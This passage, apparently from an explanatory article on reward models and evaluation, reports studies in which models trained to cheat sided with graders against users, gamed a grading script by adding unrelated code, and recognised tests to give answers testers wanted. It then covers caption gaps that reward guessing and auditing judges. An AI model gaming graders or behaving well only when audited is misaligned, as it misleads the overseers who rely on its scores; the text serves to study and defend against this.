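Højmark and colleagues also used trivial preferences about code, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the later models sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Their choices among the other three parties changed much less. The increase was clear on short Python problems and in the promise test, but smaller and mixed on ordinary programming exercises and on tasks that included an ethical dilemma.

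Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect, though its size depended heavily on the model. Among open models, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

At the early stage, the model broke its promise less often after reading either set of invented documents than it had before, perhaps because both sets drew attention to honesty. The comparison between the two sets is therefore more informative than either percentage alone. The results come from particular tasks and from versions of o3 without safety training, so they don't show how often released models behave this way.

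Højmark and colleagues' results suggest another risk for teams that train on partial views, although the study didn't vary how much the grader could see. The robot hand found its trick by trial and error, but a model that considers what its grader checks might find one by reasoning. In one transcript, a model found a grading script in its workspace and added an unrelated piece of code because the script checked for it.

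### Evidence and captions for the reward model

The most direct remedy is to show the evidence both to the reward model and to the people whose choices it learns from. If only the reward model sees a photograph, it still learns from the choices of people who didn't see the photograph. Even with the photograph, reward models can learn shortcuts from the text, so a team should run the blank-image test on them too.

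Giving a text-only reward model a caption is a cheaper option, but the model being trained can learn to exploit whatever the caption leaves out. Suppose, for illustration, that a model learning to describe photographs gains 1 point for a true detail and loses 2 for a false one. The caption for a photograph of a rehearsal doesn't mention whether the director wears glasses, and the reward model gives details of this kind an 80% chance of being true. Mentioning glasses then has an expected reward of 0.8(1) + 0.2(−2) = 0.4 points, whether or not the director wears any. Training will encourage the model to add such details even when it is guessing.

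If the reward model assigns such details only a 50% chance of being true, the expected reward for the mention is 0.5(1) + 0.5(−2) = −0.5. Training will then discourage the model from mentioning glasses that are plainly visible. These are the same two failures as in the CUDA example. A caption that mentions the glasses removes both incentives for that detail, but they remain for any detail the caption omits.

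The team could instead leave out of the score any details that the caption doesn't confirm or contradict. That removes the reward for guessing, but also any incentive to get those details right. It is better to update the captions during training. If the model starts mentioning glasses, brand names or facial expressions much more often, the team can check a sample against the photographs and add those details to the captions.

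### Auditing verdicts with the full evidence

Checking every training example against the full evidence takes more resources than most teams have. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a small number of evaluations that use all the evidence with many that don't. They also suggest letting evaluators question the system about what it did, but they describe getting reliable answers as an unsolved problem.

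Evaluations made with the full evidence can also serve as an audit of the judge. Suppose the ordinary judge passes 70% of outputs at the start of training, and auditors with the full evidence pass 65% of a random sample. Later, the judge passes 85% and the auditors pass 60%. The gap between them has grown from 5 points to 25, though the judge's pass rate alone would suggest that the model had improved. In Lang and colleagues' terms, this gap estimates *E*⁺ − *E*⁻, the amount by which the outputs look better than they are.

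With 200 audited outputs at each stage, the margin of error on the auditors' pass rate is about 7 points either way. The fall from 65% to 60% could be chance, but the gap grew too much for chance to explain. A team that sees such a change should stop training on the judge's verdicts. To find out what the judge needs to see, the team should examine the outputs that the judge passed and the auditors failed.

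The audit sample must include high-scoring outputs, because hidden failures look good. Auditors also need enough time to use the evidence, more than the three minutes the raters had for a long passage. If the team trains on some audit results, it should hold out others so that it still has an independent measure.

The system should have no way to tell which outputs auditors will check. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognise a test and choose the answer they think the testers want. If audited tasks have a different format or arrive through a different tool, a model could learn to behave well only on those tasks, and auditors would miss what it does on the rest.
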